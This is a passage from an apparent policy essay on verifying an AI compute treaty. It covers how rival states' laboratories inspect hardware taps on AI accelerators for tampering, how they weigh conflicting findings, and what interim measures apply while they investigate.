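A fears that B will falsify the taps' records, so A's laboratory concentrates on ways to alter a hash or copy a key. B's laboratory searches for hidden ways to send data out, because B fears that the taps will reveal its models. Each laboratory has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw that would help its own side, so neither state should assume that the other will report everything it finds.

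Suppose each security chip has 50,000 cells. At the false-alarm rates that Puschner and colleagues measured on their 65 nm and 90 nm chips, A's laboratory would get about 20 to 600 false alarms from its 40 specimens. Its staff would have to clean and re-image those areas before reporting anything. Suppose that after they do, a group of cells in one specimen still differs from the layout.

The laboratory now stops work on that chip, because further work could remove the cells. Imaging the transistor layer from the back leaves it in place, so B's experts can still examine the same cells. The laboratory hashes its images and sends a joint technical commission a report giving the specimen's number, the position of the cells, the method and the possible effects. The report contains no accusation, because the images cannot show who made the change or why.

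The commission has to decide whether to keep relying on the taps while it investigates. By Shavit's figures, 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in less than six days. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved at 65 nm, one microscope would need about two days just to image the transistor layer of a single 4 mm² security chip. Because a training run could finish before the investigation does, the agreement should specify interim measures in advance. For example, B might have to disconnect the groups of accelerators from one another or accept inspectors in the halls until the commission reaches a conclusion.

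Such measures would burden B, and A could abuse them by reporting minor faults whenever B had an important job to finish. The agreement could limit how many times a year each side may trigger them on its own evidence. Measures would not count towards the limit if both laboratories had reported the same change.

B's laboratory then examines the same position on its own specimens. If it finds the same change, the masks or the design files are the likely source, and the commission replaces all the taps. If the change appears in only one specimen, someone may have altered that unit later, or the factory may have used a second set of masks for part of the batch. The commission can open some of the reserve taps and inspect the factory's records to find out which happened.

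The matter goes to the two governments only after the laboratories have reported what they saw and the commission has judged whether the taps still work as intended. The governments then have to decide whether B broke the agreement and how to respond. They will also use intelligence and other evidence that they cannot show the commission.

### When the two laboratories disagree

B's laboratory might instead deny that A's specimen was altered. To work out how much each laboratory's answer should count, suppose the specimen has a 1% prior chance of being altered. Each laboratory detects 95% of altered specimens and, after all its checks, wrongly reports 2% of unaltered ones as altered.

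After a report from A alone, the probability of an alteration is:

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 32%

If an independent second laboratory reports the same thing, the probability rises to about 96%. If it honestly reports finding nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. But B's laboratory might deny the change regardless of what it found, to protect its government, in which case its denial would carry no information and the probability would stay at 32%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but in every case a confirmation from the accused side is much stronger evidence than a denial.

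Teams from both states should therefore re-examine the disputed specimen together. Each team brings its own software and watches the other clean and image the chip. They also open several reserve taps and a set of control chips, some of which a third party has altered at positions neither team knows. If one team keeps missing the planted changes, its denial deserves little weight. If A's team keeps reporting changes in unaltered control chips, its original finding looks doubtful.

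A might also have planted the change in its own specimen to embarrass B. The custody records and the seals on the other taps help, but they may not show who made the change if only one chip has it. The commission should be able to report that it cannot tell. A reasonable response would be to replace that batch of taps and open more specimens from the next, without treating B as guilty.

A joint laboratory would be a good place to do this work, store the reserve specimens and agree on methods, but it could not replace the national laboratories. A government is unlikely to rely for its security on a laboratory where its rival's staff handle the evidence, and each side needs experts who can tell it in private whether the other's claim is plausible. By the earlier estimates, two medium-sized laboratories would together cost $22–26 million a year, about 4% of the $600 million that the 20,000 accelerators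 in the example would cost at the H100's price.

The national laboratories, like the American military's, will want to keep some of their methods secret. If a secret method finds a change in a chip, the state can reveal the method to prove its claim, or it can ask the joint laboratory to examine the square millimetre containing the change and hope that ordinary methods also show it.
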